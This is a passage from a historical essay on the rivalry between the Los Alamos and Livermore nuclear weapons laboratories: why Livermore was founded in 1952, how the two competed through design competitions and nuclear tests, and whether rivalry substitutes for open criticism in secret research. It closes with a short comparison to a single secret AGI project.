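# Rival nuclear weapons laboratories as a check on error in secret research

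## What do the weapons laboratories do, and why is error hard to catch in secret research?

The United States has two laboratories that can each design a nuclear warhead, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. The government owns both, and their warhead work is secret. Los Alamos opened in 1943, during the Manhattan Project, and built the first nuclear devices within about two years. Livermore opened in 1952 to give Los Alamos a competitor. The two have competed for work and criticised each other's designs ever since.

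It is odd for a government to pay twice for the same secret expertise. One common defence is that scientists who work in secret can be wrong for a long time without finding out, and a rival group with access to the same secrets might notice their errors.

### Who does what

Either Los Alamos or Livermore designs a warhead's nuclear explosive package, the part that produces the nuclear yield. A third laboratory, Sandia, handles the rest. Its engineers build the radar, the arming and firing systems and the controls against unauthorised use, and fit the warhead to the missile or aircraft that carries it. Sandia began as a division of Los Alamos and became a separate organisation in 1949.

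Sandia can test most of its components above ground, so the end of nuclear testing in 1992 changed its work fairly little. Los Alamos and Livermore have no comparable way to test a complete nuclear explosive package, so undetected error is mostly a problem with the package.

During the Cold War the rivalry covered whole warheads. Sandia opened a branch next to Livermore in 1956 so that each design laboratory had its own engineering partner, and the two teams competed hard for each new weapon. Even then the duplication was only partial, because both teams shared a radar group and a neutron generator group in Albuquerque, where Sandia has its main site.

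The military sets the requirements for the weapons that the two design laboratories develop, and a civilian agency funds and oversees the work. That agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) from 1947 to 1975, and since 2000 it has been the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. NNSA's federal staff oversee about 59,000 contractor employees at eight sites: the three laboratories, four production sites and the former test site in Nevada, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). They are now running five warhead modernisation programmes. NNSA asked for $27.4 billion for weapons activities in fiscal 2027, as the trade publication ExchangeMonitor reported in *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026).

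### What secrecy does to criticism

In open science, people the original researchers did not choose find many of the mistakes. In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two chemists working at the University of Utah, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop cell. Within weeks scientists in many countries had built their own cells. Most of the well-equipped groups found no evidence of fusion and said so in public, and by the end of the year few physicists still believed the claim.

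That worked because the claim was public, so anyone could look for the flaw, and because other groups could get the materials and repeat the experiment. Many of the critics were strangers with different training and no stake in the Utah result. They could also make a name for themselves by refuting a famous finding. Open criticism is neither quick nor reliable, and wrong results can sit in journals for years, but critics don't need anyone's permission to start.

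Classification damages these mechanisms unevenly. Publication of the design itself stops altogether: a report on a warhead goes only to people who hold a clearance and need the information for their work. Criticism by strangers stops with it. Replication remains possible in principle, but only for a group with the right materials, computer codes and experimental facilities, and no university has them. (Much of the underlying physics is open, and laboratory scientists publish on it, so a mistake in general theory may still meet an outside critic. A mistake in how one particular warhead depends on that theory will not.)

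Scientists with clearances can still have an incentive to refute each other's work, because they are as ambitious as any others. A government can create a rival laboratory with a reason to find fault if it is willing to pay for one and give its staff access to the classified work.

Even official overseers have trouble seeing the work. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the chair of a safety board complained in a letter to Congress that the board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. The dispute is about the safety of operations at the Nevada site and has no direct bearing on whether a warhead design is sound. But if an official watchdog cannot read the full reports, a sceptical professor cannot either.

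The most useful public source on this subject is the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study that Congress ordered. It defines a peer reviewer in the traditional sense as an expert who is independent of the work and could have done it. People who meet both conditions are hard to find.

Colleagues in the same laboratory have the expertise to review a design, but they are not independent, because they share computer codes, teachers and a director with the people they are reviewing. The JASON group, a panel of scientists who advise the government on technical questions, is independent, but its members may come from other fields, and the committee did not count them as full peers because they could not do the work themselves. Military officers know what they need from a warhead, but that does not equip them to check its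 physics. Britain shares some nuclear secrets with the United States under a 1958 agreement, but its weapons laboratory belongs to a foreign government and has its own work to do. Within the United States, only the other design laboratory has both the expertise and the independence to review the work.

The National Academies committee said that having two laboratories was valuable partly because the second reduced the risk of "groupthink or blind spots among the designers". This judgement deserves some weight, since the members had experience of research and management in universities, industry and national laboratories. But every member held a security clearance, and the committee held its laboratory meetings in classified settings where the details required it. The public can therefore check rather little of the evidence behind the committee's published conclusions, just as it can check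 little of the secret research itself.

### A test, a competition and a review

The weapons programme has relied on nuclear tests, design competitions and peer review to catch errors, and each of these reveals quite different things. Accounts of the two laboratories tend to overlook these differences and treat the rivalry as a single check on error.

In a nuclear test, the laboratory sets off a device and measures what happens. The United States did this 1,032 times between 1945 and 1992, according to the National Academies study, which leaves out joint tests with Britain. The official American total is 1,054. Tests are a valuable check on error because a designer's seniority or eloquence cannot change the result. Designers needed this check because results were sometimes, as the committee wrote, "strikingly different from the best predictions then available". The committee suggested that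 "experiments" would often be a better word than "tests", because designers were exploring new ideas, a number of which did not perform as expected.

But a test usually involved only the nuclear explosive package, not the complete warhead, and covered one set of conditions. Designers used computer models, corrected against test data, to estimate how a weapon would behave in other conditions.

In a design competition, both laboratories design a warhead for the same requirement and one design is chosen. Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies committee wrote that design competition "is not a type of peer review". Competitors try to produce a better design, whereas reviewers look for faults in a design that already exists. Losing a competition does not mean a design is faulty, and the winning design may still contain an error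 that neither team has noticed.

A competition can still expose mistakes indirectly, because the customer has two answers to compare. How much it exposes depends on how far it goes. Some competitions, which the committee called design studies, stop at paper analysis and simulation. Full competitions during the Cold War continued through engineering and prototypes to a nuclear test. When a design failed at that last stage, the test revealed the error, and the competition had only produced the design to be tested.

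In peer review, qualified people examine the work and say what they think is wrong with it. The reviewers may be colleagues from the same laboratory or, in interlaboratory peer review, experts from another one. The most aggressive form is a red team, which sets out to find serious flaws. Since 2003 the law has required red teams, with members from all three laboratories, as part of the annual assessment of whether each warhead type still meets its standard. Every review ends in an opinion, which the designers can dispute. If they do, somebody has to decide who is right.

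Much of the committee's praise for competition concerns inventions, such as smaller and lighter warheads that could fit on submarine missiles, and better safety and security features. These are good evidence that competition made the laboratories more creative, but much weaker evidence that either laboratory caught the other's mistakes. The committee found that peer review between the laboratories in the same period was less frequent and less formal than it later became, and tended to happen after a test had failed. There was less need for it because the designs would be tested anyway.

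### Tests until 1992, none since

The United States last set off a nuclear weapon in 1992. Congress forced the halt that year with a bill that imposed a nine-month moratorium on testing, called for an end to all tests after 1996 and told the government to negotiate a test ban treaty. The Senate passed it 68 to 26, and the House agreed (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). President George H. W. Bush attacked the bill and threatened to veto it, but he signed it.

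The moratorium is now a policy that one president after another has chosen to continue, with little legal force behind it. The 1992 law prohibits tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), so the prohibition has lapsed under its own terms. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999 and it has never entered into force. The moratorium allows subcritical experiments, which involve nuclear material but no self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories had carried out 34 of these by May 2024.

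In October 2025 President Trump put the policy in doubt by writing on social media that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. He also told CBS that without tests "you don't really know how they're gonna work". Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department owns the laboratories, said the tests would be "noncritical explosions", with no nuclear yield (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*).

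Officials have contradicted one another ever since. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the country "will return to testing" but gave no date, according to a report carried by Space War. The same month the NNSA told the laboratories in a memo to carry out the president's directive on testing, one of a set of objectives for the end of 2028, according to Salem (*NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity*, 2026). In March the nominee to command American nuclear forces saw no need for warhead tests, according to Navy Times (*Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). In May Wright also saw no need, but acknowledged that the president could order a test anyway, according to ExchangeMonitor (*Wright*, 2026). By August Yeaw was arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations, according to Defense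 Daily (*Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*).

On 24 September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* confirmed that the United States had still not resumed nuclear testing. An underground blast in Nevada six days later used only chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026) described it as an experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. On 9 October, the head of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns against testing, still described resumption as a threat in *The CTBT at 30* (2026). No American nuclear test had been reported by early December.

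The official timetable allows 24 to 36 months between a president's decision and a test, according to the Congressional Research Service, so even a firm order in October 2025 might not have produced a test yet. The lack of a line for testing in the 2027 budget request is also inconclusive, because NNSA has paid for test readiness out of other accounts since 2010. The moratorium holds for now, but it is less secure than it was two years ago.

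Nuclear tests stopped in 1992, and full design competitions for the nuclear explosive package essentially stopped with them. The government set up stockpile stewardship, a programme that judges warheads by inspection, experiment and simulation. The National Academies committee called a nuclear test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'", and without tests the laboratories had to rely far more on review by peers. A peer is supposed to be someone who could have done the work, but the committee warned in 2015 that the laboratories would soon have nobody left with first-hand experience of designing a package and learning from its test.

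### The question for a single AGI project

The two laboratories are therefore a good case for studying whether rivalry between two closed groups can replace some of the criticism that secrecy shuts out. Until 1992, a nuclear test in Nevada could expose a bad design that both laboratories had missed, and everyone with a clearance would learn of the failure. Since testing ended, the rival laboratory has often been the last fully qualified critic to review a design.

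The question has come up again with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some people expect or favour a single AGI project, in which one organisation, probably with government backing, does all the leading development in a country or alliance. Such a project would have no competitor at home, and if it also worked in secret, it would lose most of the outside critics that the weapons laboratories lost. It could maintain two rival teams internally, as the American weapons programme has done since 1952, but it is an open question whether they would catch each other's mistakes or make the same ones.

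## Why was a second weapons laboratory founded in 1952?

The people who founded the second laboratory were more concerned with getting a hydrogen bomb before the Soviet Union did than with catching errors. Several of them thought Los Alamos was too slow or too timid to build one.

### The quarrel over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon on 29 August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Every American nuclear weapon until then had been a fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, gets much of its energy by fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, had suggested such a bomb in 1942 and thought the government was neglecting it.

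Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called for an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the chairman, objected that it would kill too many innocent people. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, thought the growing stock of fission bombs was enough to defend the country. His opinion mattered because he chaired the General Advisory Committee (GAC), the panel of scientists who advised the AEC. The GAC recommended against a crash programme. Supporters replied that the Russians would get the weapon sooner or later. As the physicist Herbert York later summed up their case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, holding back would be at best a deliberate decision to become a second-class power.

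President Truman settled the matter on 31 January 1950. When Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings, Truman cut him off and signed the order, as Meade recounts in *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (2018). But the order left the AEC and the Defense Department to agree on the pace, and they kept arguing about it for two more years.

Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, put the laboratory back on a six-day week. Teller had distrusted Bradbury's priorities since 1946, when Bradbury chose to concentrate on better fission bombs and Teller told *Time* magazine that the situation at Los Alamos was "catastrophic". In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the idea that made a hydrogen bomb practical. Teller still left for Chicago that autumn, because he had decided that the country needed a second laboratory and felt he could not argue for one while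 working at the first.

### Teller's campaign and Lawrence's airfield

In the traditional story, Teller and his Air Force allies defeated Oppenheimer and a complacent AEC. A version of it was in print by 1954. Livermore's own historian, Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, called the story "not so much wrong as partisan, highly colored, and incomplete". Hacker worked for one of the parties, but he based his account on letters and office files from the time, which mention people the traditional story leaves out.

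The most important of them was Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. After the Soviet test, Lawrence proposed a particle accelerator to make material for hydrogen bombs. The prototype of its front end alone was a vacuum chamber sixty feet long and sixty feet across, too big for the Berkeley site, so in 1950 the AEC took over a disused naval air station at Livermore, forty miles away. The accelerator never ran without trouble. Prospectors then found so much uranium on the Colorado Plateau that one of the main arguments for the accelerator no longer held, and the AEC ended the programme in August 1952. By then the AEC owned a large, half-used site that already had links to Lawrence's laboratory.

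Berkeley also had people who had worked on a thermonuclear test. In February 1950 York, who had just finished his doctorate under Lawrence, flew to Los Alamos with a colleague to ask how they could help. They promised to measure the temperature of a thermonuclear reaction during a test in the Pacific, and more than fifty people from Berkeley worked on the experiment. The explosion on 9 May 1951 destroyed their detectors in a fraction of a second, but the data had already travelled through buried cables to a recording station. The group broke up soon afterwards, but Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor as AEC chairman, both remembered how well it had done.

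Nobody seems to have planned either project as a step towards a second weapons laboratory. Teller had that idea and proposed it in December 1951 to the GAC, which turned him down. Oppenheimer's summary of the meeting for Dean did not mention the discussion, according to *Notes for Chapter Fourteen* from *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner who disliked the GAC's attitude, went to Lawrence the same month and asked about a second laboratory near Berkeley. Lawrence liked the idea. He sent York around the country to sound out its supporters, and in February 1952 he showed Teller the Livermore site.

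The Air Force also pushed for a second laboratory. Its chief scientist, David Griggs, brought Teller onto the service's science board, and with the board's chairman, General James Doolittle, he arranged for Teller to brief the Secretary of Defense in March 1952. In *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), the Livermore physicist Tom Ramos stresses that Teller, a professor from Chicago, could not have got that meeting on his own. Ramos also suspects that Griggs was coordinating with Lawrence, whom he knew from wartime radar research, but says he knows of no record of it. The Air Force had meanwhile tried to set up its own weapons laboratory near Chicago with the University of Illinois, so if the AEC kept refusing, it risked having a rival that it did not control.

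After the briefing, the dispute moved up to a committee of the National Security Council on which Dean sat. In his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense* to Dean and the Secretary of State that spring, William Foster asked for an "intensification and broadening of effort" on thermonuclear weapons. He wrote that it was safest to assume the Russians might be as far along as the Americans, and that it would be disastrous if the Russians developed the weapons first.

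Dean gave way, and both he and Oppenheimer later testified that the young Berkeley physicists and the ready-made site had helped to change their minds. York thought Lawrence's offer had changed the argument. Opponents had been fighting a proposal for a new institution "somewhere", at unknown cost, and now they faced one for a branch of an existing laboratory that could start almost at once.

### A laboratory without a charter

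The AEC approved surprisingly little on 27 May 1952. The commissioners decided to ask the University of California to do instrument work and component testing for the thermonuclear programme. In a letter of 13 June, the AEC's director of military application, Fields (1952), told the Radiation Laboratory to agree early with Bradbury on the measurements it would make for Los Alamos, and to fit its first steps to that work. Money was part of the reason for the small start. Until Congress passed a supplementary budget, Fields was not sure he could pay for new buildings. York's first formal plan that month assumed a staff of as few as 81.

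Teller was furious. He thought the AEC was making a token gesture to satisfy the Pentagon, and he threatened to quit unless the new laboratory could design thermonuclear weapons itself. Lawrence calmed him down, and Dean, who did not want to antagonise Teller's admirers in the Pentagon, agreed to his demand.

Livermore opened on 2 September 1952, with York in charge, 123 employees and a projected budget of $600,000. About fifty of the staff were still in Berkeley. Six days later, Dean wrote that it would be "impossible" for the AEC to write the laboratory a specific charter. According to Ramos, Dean's worries led to an unwritten rule that Livermore was not to compete with Los Alamos for staff and scarce materials or duplicate its designs.

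### Scarce talent against fresh ideas

The main argument against a second laboratory, reflected in Dean's worry about staff, was that the country did not have enough good weapons scientists for two. Los Alamos had nearly collapsed when the war ended. Its theoretical division, which had the main responsibility for conceptual design, shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946. A new laboratory might recruit from the same small pool and leave the country with two weak teams.

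Hans Bethe, who had led that division during the war, answered the charge by Teller's allies that Los Alamos was overcautious. In his *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, he argued that a laboratory usually reaches its goal sooner by working steadily and avoiding mistakes than by chasing novel schemes before it has done the groundwork. He also thought that the true technical history put the agitation for a second laboratory in a completely different light. Bethe admitted that he had written in some anger, and he was defending his old laboratory.

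The timetable supports him, at least on the hydrogen bomb. In October 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission (1951) told the Defense Department that no thermonuclear device would be ready to test before the winter of 1952–53. Los Alamos fired the first one, in a test called Mike, on 1 November 1952. Livermore had been open for two months. If the purpose of a second laboratory was to get the first hydrogen bomb sooner, it came too late to make much difference. (The threat of a rival may have hurried Los Alamos along during 1951 and 1952, but the announced schedule suggests that the effect was small.)

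Supporters had a better argument in the amount of work. The Air Force wanted very powerful bombs for its long-range aircraft. The Army, after Chinese troops nearly destroyed one of its armies in Korea, wanted small weapons for the battlefield, and the Navy wanted some that carrier aircraft could drop. Los Alamos was struggling to serve all three, but the AEC could have tried to enlarge it instead of founding a separate laboratory. To justify a new one, supporters also had to believe that Los Alamos was ignoring good ideas and that competition would help. Teller certainly believed both.

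### Did anyone want a check on error?

The National Academies committee made its remark about groupthink and blind spots in its account of the founding. It also mentioned Teller's complaint about the hydrogen bomb, the stimulus that skilled rivals give each other, and the wider range of designs that two laboratories would consider.

The idea of groupthink is hard to find in what officials wrote at the time, and no one in the papers described here asked Livermore to look for mistakes in Los Alamos's work. The word itself was coined late in the campaign, by the journalist William Whyte in *Fortune* magazine in March 1952. Foster's reason for wanting a second laboratory was the Soviet Union. The AEC's decision in May concerned instruments and components. In his plan of June 1952, York promised measurements for Los Alamos and a contribution to the "longer range development of new ideas". Later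 that year, in a progress report, *Thermonuclear Weapon Capability*, the AEC gave the new group two main jobs: research leading to "new or extended" design concepts, and instruments to record data from weapon tests.

Competition was a less official purpose than people now remember. In September 1952 Livermore's formal task was to help Los Alamos, and Dean was declining to write any charter. Mark Herrmann, who directs weapons physics and design at Livermore, has said that the laboratory was "explicitly founded to provide competition in the design of nuclear weapons", and the National Academies committee wrote that it had a charter to work on designs that differed from those of Los Alamos and competed with them. Both statements describe what Livermore soon became. Sybil Francis's thesis *Warhead politics* calls the rule against duplication an "informal mandate", which fits the record better.

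Teller came closest to the modern argument, but not until a June 1996 interview, *Starting Livermore*. He said that science normally advances through careful discussion among many people, but that secrecy had limited discussion of the hydrogen bomb to a few, who had almost stopped the work. Open discussion was impossible, so the only alternative he saw was "two competing groups, to make the wrong decision much less likely".

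This is a real argument for rivalry as a substitute for open criticism, and Teller said it had been his reason in 1951. But he was recalling events 45 years old and justifying the main campaign of his life to a former director of Livermore. The mistake he had in mind was that a small group of advisers might drop a promising idea, and he went on to say that he wanted the "uninterrupted development of all real possibilities". A second team can help with that by working on what the first has rejected. Teller did not mention the separate task of finding a hidden flaw in a warhead that the first team has already built.

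The National Academies committee's explanation about blind spots is reasonable if the term means neglected ideas. But the papers of 1951 and 1952 offer little support for the idea that the government founded Livermore to check Los Alamos's work. Someone may have made that argument in the closed briefings where some of the debate took place, but the rule against duplicating Los Alamos designs discouraged Livermore from finding mistakes by repeating the work.

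### Fizzles

Relations between the two laboratories started badly. Newspapers wrongly credited Livermore with the Mike test, which annoyed the Los Alamos scientists who had done the work. Livermore's first two test devices, fired in Nevada in 1953, then produced far less energy than their designers had predicted, and a photograph of the bent tower left by one of them became well known. Los Alamos scientists were "gleeful", according to *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman 2023), an article that Los Alamos published. Another Livermore design fell far short at Bikini in 1954.

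The National Academies committee cited these failures as evidence that Livermore was "taking a fresh look at weapons design". That is a generous reading, because Livermore's designers were novices returning to ideas that Los Alamos had passed over, in some cases perhaps for good reasons. In any case, it took a nuclear test to settle the question. The Los Alamos scientists enjoyed the result, but there is no sign that they had predicted it in a formal review.

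The quarrel became public in 1954, when the journalists James Shepley and Clay Blair published a book that made Teller the hero of the hydrogen bomb and accused Los Alamos of delaying its development. As Time reported in *The H-Bomb Delay*, they admitted that Los Alamos had built the bomb but credited Livermore with spurring it on through "competition". In a press statement that September, Bradbury (1954) complained that the accusations came from people "who do not and cannot know the classified facts". Secrecy made the history of the rivalry hard to correct. Bradbury could not publish those facts either, and Bethe's detailed rebuttal stayed secret for almost three decades, until it appeared in 1982.

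### Why Livermore survived

The Livermore laboratory's first designs failed two years running, but Hacker found that these failures hardly affected its growth. Its staff passed a thousand, and its budget doubled in a year to $14 million.

Before Livermore had tested anything, the AEC had planned for it to have about 1,200 people by July 1954, so the expansion did not depend on early results. The laboratory also had strong patrons. Dean had created it under pressure from the Defense Department, and closing it after two bad years would have reopened the dispute at a time when the Soviet Union was testing its own thermonuclear devices. Lawrence believed that bright young people with decent support and a rough direction would find the right approach, and he did not expect them to do so at once. On 2 September 1954, when the laboratory still had no successful weapon design, he told the AEC that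 he was giving York the title of director, a job York was already doing.

Nuclear testing helped too. Failed tests embarrassed Livermore's designers but quickly showed them their errors, so they could change the design and try again. Their fission designs began to work in Nevada in 1955 and their thermonuclear designs in the Pacific the following year, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998). The laboratory received its first weapon assignment in 1955, a warhead for the Navy's Regulus II cruise missile. The Navy never deployed the missile, but the design was used in a bomb for carrier aircraft. Livermore also worked on artillery shells for the Army, but it was still a fairly minor supplier. The Soviet Union set up its own second weapons laboratory in 1955.

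Teller changed Livermore's position at a naval conference in 1956, when he promised that within five years the laboratory could design a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile. The warhead would have to be less than a tenth of the size of any comparable weapon yet built, and his audience was shocked. But the Navy badly wanted such a missile, and in June 1957 it assigned the warhead for its new Polaris missile to Livermore.

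The first sixteen warheads arrived in July 1960, within Teller's deadline. By then the United States had stopped nuclear testing, in a pause that lasted almost three years, and Livermore had changed the design since its last test. Its designers relied on computer models to judge the changes. That November, the submarine *George Washington* went on patrol with sixteen armed missiles.

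## How did the two laboratories compete while they could test?

Teller won the Polaris warhead for Livermore with a bold promise at a conference, but later contests were more formal. Cochran, Arkin and colleagues wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (1987) that from about 1960 most new warheads came out of "keen competition" between the two laboratories. They compiled the book for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured arms control, and used official documents as far as they could.

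### From a requirement to a warhead

A new warhead usually began with a requirement from one of the armed services, which wanted a weapon for a particular missile, aircraft or gun. The service specified how large and heavy the warhead could be and how big an explosion it had to produce. Military and civilian officials then studied the concept on paper (Phase 1), assessed whether the warhead was feasible (Phase 2), and collected firmer designs and cost estimates (Phase 2A). After that, the government chose one laboratory's team.

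Phase 3, development engineering, started once the Defense Department approved the design. The warhead got its number at this point (the Polaris warhead was the W47), and planners set quantities and a timetable. The factories prepared their machinery in Phase 4 and made the first unit in Phase 5. Phase 6 covered mass production and the warhead's years in service, and Phase 7 covered its retirement.

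In practice the government could choose later than this, because full competitions continued as far as a nuclear test, and it could also change its choice. In July 1964 two warheads for the Army's Lance missile entered Phase 3, one from each laboratory. The government cancelled the Los Alamos warhead two months later and the Livermore one in 1966. For Sprint, a missile meant to shoot down incoming warheads, the government started with a Livermore design in 1965 and switched to a Los Alamos design in January 1968.

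Many proposed warheads never reached production. By 1986 the United States had produced 71 types of warhead and cancelled another 29 during development, and Cochran and colleagues thought that several dozen more had probably never got past a paper study.

Los Alamos had designed 53 of the 71 weapon types. It had a long head start, since it designed every weapon that entered the stockpile before 1958. Of the 29 types still in service in 1986, Los Alamos had designed 17 and Livermore 12. Livermore also had more people working on weapons in 1985, about 3,950 compared with about 3,170 at Los Alamos.

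### The test decided who was right

Each laboratory expected to have to test whatever it promised on paper. The United States carried out 1,032 tests, roughly twenty for every formal competition, so most of them cannot have decided a competition. Some were experiments to learn more about the physics. In others, designers tried out a warhead under development or checked a finished one shortly before or after it entered service. Cochran and colleagues put about 79 per cent of the tests in these groups. In many of the rest, the military exposed equipment to a nuclear explosion to see what survived.

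Each laboratory reviewed its own design before a test, and sometimes brought in outsiders to examine the science and the computer codes. The test then showed how far the device's performance differed from the designers' prediction. If a device fell short, all three laboratories received the results and used them to find and fix the flaw. Each laboratory could therefore learn from its rival's failures, unlike companies whose competitors hide their failed prototypes.

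Because they had test results like these, the laboratories had less need to review each other's work formally. By the 1980s a test took one to two years to prepare and cost between $6 million and $70 million. Tests were slower and more expensive than most experiments, but neither laboratory could dispute the results.

Some mistakes got past the designers, the rival laboratory and the test programme. The laboratories mostly tested new designs, and only occasionally took a warhead out of the stockpile to see whether it still worked. According to the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, design flaws common to a whole type of warhead turned up from time to time after it had entered service. The book's section on stockpile reliability covers five types, including the Polaris warhead.

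### Why Livermore took more risks

In her 1995 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Warhead politics*, the political scientist Sybil Francis asked why two laboratories with essentially the same mission had pursued it so differently. She concluded that they faced different incentives, and she named four influences: military demand for weapons, the informal rule against duplication, support in Congress for competition, and Livermore's position as the "second lab".

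Los Alamos could win an assignment by improving a design it had already proved. Livermore was not supposed to copy that design, and a near copy would have attracted few customers anyway, since the armed services already had a supplier. Livermore had to offer something smaller, lighter or otherwise new, and to accept that more of its ideas would fail. Congress wanted the competition to continue, which gave Livermore some protection when its ideas failed.

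Francis later told Markoff (2011), in *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*, that the rivalry gave Livermore an entrepreneurial culture with "a less conservative approach to weapons design and riskier endeavors". While researching, she had found photographs from the Nevada tests of 1955, including one of a weapons developer sitting with his sandwich on a suitcase bomb. She thought they showed how casual Livermore was compared with the more formal and bureaucratic Los Alamos.

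The fizzles of 1953 and 1954 and the Polaris promise are better evidence of how people design warheads than a lunch break is, because in both cases Livermore staked its reputation on something nobody had made work. Its scientists also saw themselves as risk-takers and, according to Washington Monthly, regarded their counterparts at Los Alamos as stodgy and risk-averse. In the late 1980s one of them joked to the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy."

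Livermore issued Francis's thesis as one of its own reports, so she was not a complete outsider. But she also concluded that the rivalry had helped to drive the arms race, so she was not simply repeating the laboratory's view of itself.

### More designs or fewer mistakes?

The public evidence that the rivalry widened the search for good designs is much better than the evidence that it caught mistakes.

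In a later competition, for the submarine missile warhead that became the W88, the military put particular stress on small size, and the National Academies committee found that both laboratories achieved notable reductions. The committee also credited competition with advances in safety, such as a chemical explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. Cochran and colleagues instead trace that explosive to several serious accidents in the 1950s and 1960s in which the ordinary explosive in a nuclear weapon detonated. Both accounts may be true, with the accidents creating the demand and the rivalry producing a better answer to it, but the competition probably does not deserve all the credit.

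The most specific claim comes from the Energy Research and Development Administration, which ran the weapons programme for a few years after the AEC. In 1976 it reported "dozens of instances" in which one laboratory had surpassed the other's approach, or had succeeded with an idea that the other had discarded as infeasible or not useful. The agency owned both laboratories, so it was not a neutral source. Even if the true number was much smaller, the report describes a real kind of error correction, because a team that wrongly rejects a good idea may never find out unless somebody else tries it.

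Approving a bad design is a different mistake, and the rivalry seems to have done less about it. A nuclear test would probably have exposed a serious flaw in a Los Alamos design with or without a competitor in California, but it would not have supplied an alternative. (The competitor might also have helped to explain the failure, since it saw the results.)

Competitors have a motive to look for each other's faults. During a dispute in the 1970s, Teller remarked that the laboratories needed each other "to keep each other honest". The best-known cases come from the last years of testing, when Los Alamos challenged Livermore's X-ray laser and Livermore challenged the safety of the W88, a Los Alamos design. Two famous disputes are few compared with more than 50 competitions. Classified files may contain smaller criticisms, but there were so few formal reviews that the laboratories had few occasions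 to make them.

It is also unclear how much of the wider search required a second institution. During the Manhattan Project, Los Alamos scientists pursued two bomb designs in parallel, and the committee wrote that competition inside the laboratory continued until Livermore opened. But both teams worked for the same director, who could end the contest whenever he liked, while the director of Los Alamos could not stop Livermore from trying something he thought foolish.

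### Did the rivalry feed the arms race?

Livermore depended on unusual designs, so it had a reason to seek customers for them. In 1958 Samuel Cohen, a physicist at the research institute RAND, developed the concept of what became known as the neutron bomb, a weapon that would kill mainly by radiation and cause less blast. In 1960 Livermore lobbied the Pentagon hard to set a requirement for battlefield weapons of this kind, according to Cochran and colleagues. This reversed the official procedure, because the laboratory already had a weapon in mind and wanted the military to ask for it.

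The Eisenhower administration refused, but Livermore kept its research on two such weapons a high priority and successfully tested a device underground in early 1962. The rival Lance warheads of 1964 appear to have been neutron weapons, and so were the two designs for Sprint. The Los Alamos warhead for Sprint went into production in 1974. After several cancellations, the United States built about 380 neutron warheads for Lance in the early 1980s, more than twenty years after Livermore began promoting the weapon for battlefield use.

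Francis told Markoff that competition between the laboratories was as significant as the contest with the Soviet Union, and perhaps more so, "in driving innovation in the arms race". She thought it had been essential to the development of intercontinental missiles, which needed lighter and more powerful warheads. Mello (2014), a critic of the laboratories who heads the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, told a commission reviewing the Energy Department's laboratories that peer review was good but that excessive duplication led to "entrepreneurial mission inflation".

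Defenders of the laboratories accept much of this history but draw a different conclusion from it. Herrmann, the Livermore weapons director, told Bartman that the laboratories' relationship had "made all of our systems stronger". The National Academies committee wrote that the competitions had helped the country to meet a changing threat throughout the Cold War. Both sides agree that the rivalry produced more capable weapons, but they disagree about whether those weapons made the country safer. Francis does not belong clearly to either side. In 2011 she was exploring whether the government should encourage similar competition in other fields of research.

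Another, more direct defence of the laboratories is that they did not decide what to build. The military set the requirements, and the president approved the number of warheads each year. But a laboratory could try to influence the requirements, as Teller's promise on Polaris showed and the neutron bomb showed again four years later.

Rivalry between the armed services could by itself lead to more warhead designs. In the mid-1960s the Air Force and the Navy planned to use the same warhead design on their new multiple-warhead missiles. The plan collapsed because each service wanted its own re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead on its way down. The government cancelled the shared warhead in December 1967 and replaced it with two others, and the services deployed almost 7,000 of these during the 1970s. Livermore designed both, so competition between the laboratories cannot explain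 why there were two.

Francis's comparison with the Soviet Union cannot be checked, because nobody can rerun the Cold War with a single American laboratory. But she was talking about innovation, and the neutron bomb and Polaris support her claim. The rivalry is a poorer explanation for how many weapons the country built. Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals in both 1967 and 1977, but American factories were producing seventeen types of warhead at once in the second half of 1967, near the peak of the stockpile, and only one for most of 1977.

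## How is a warhead judged when it cannot be tested?

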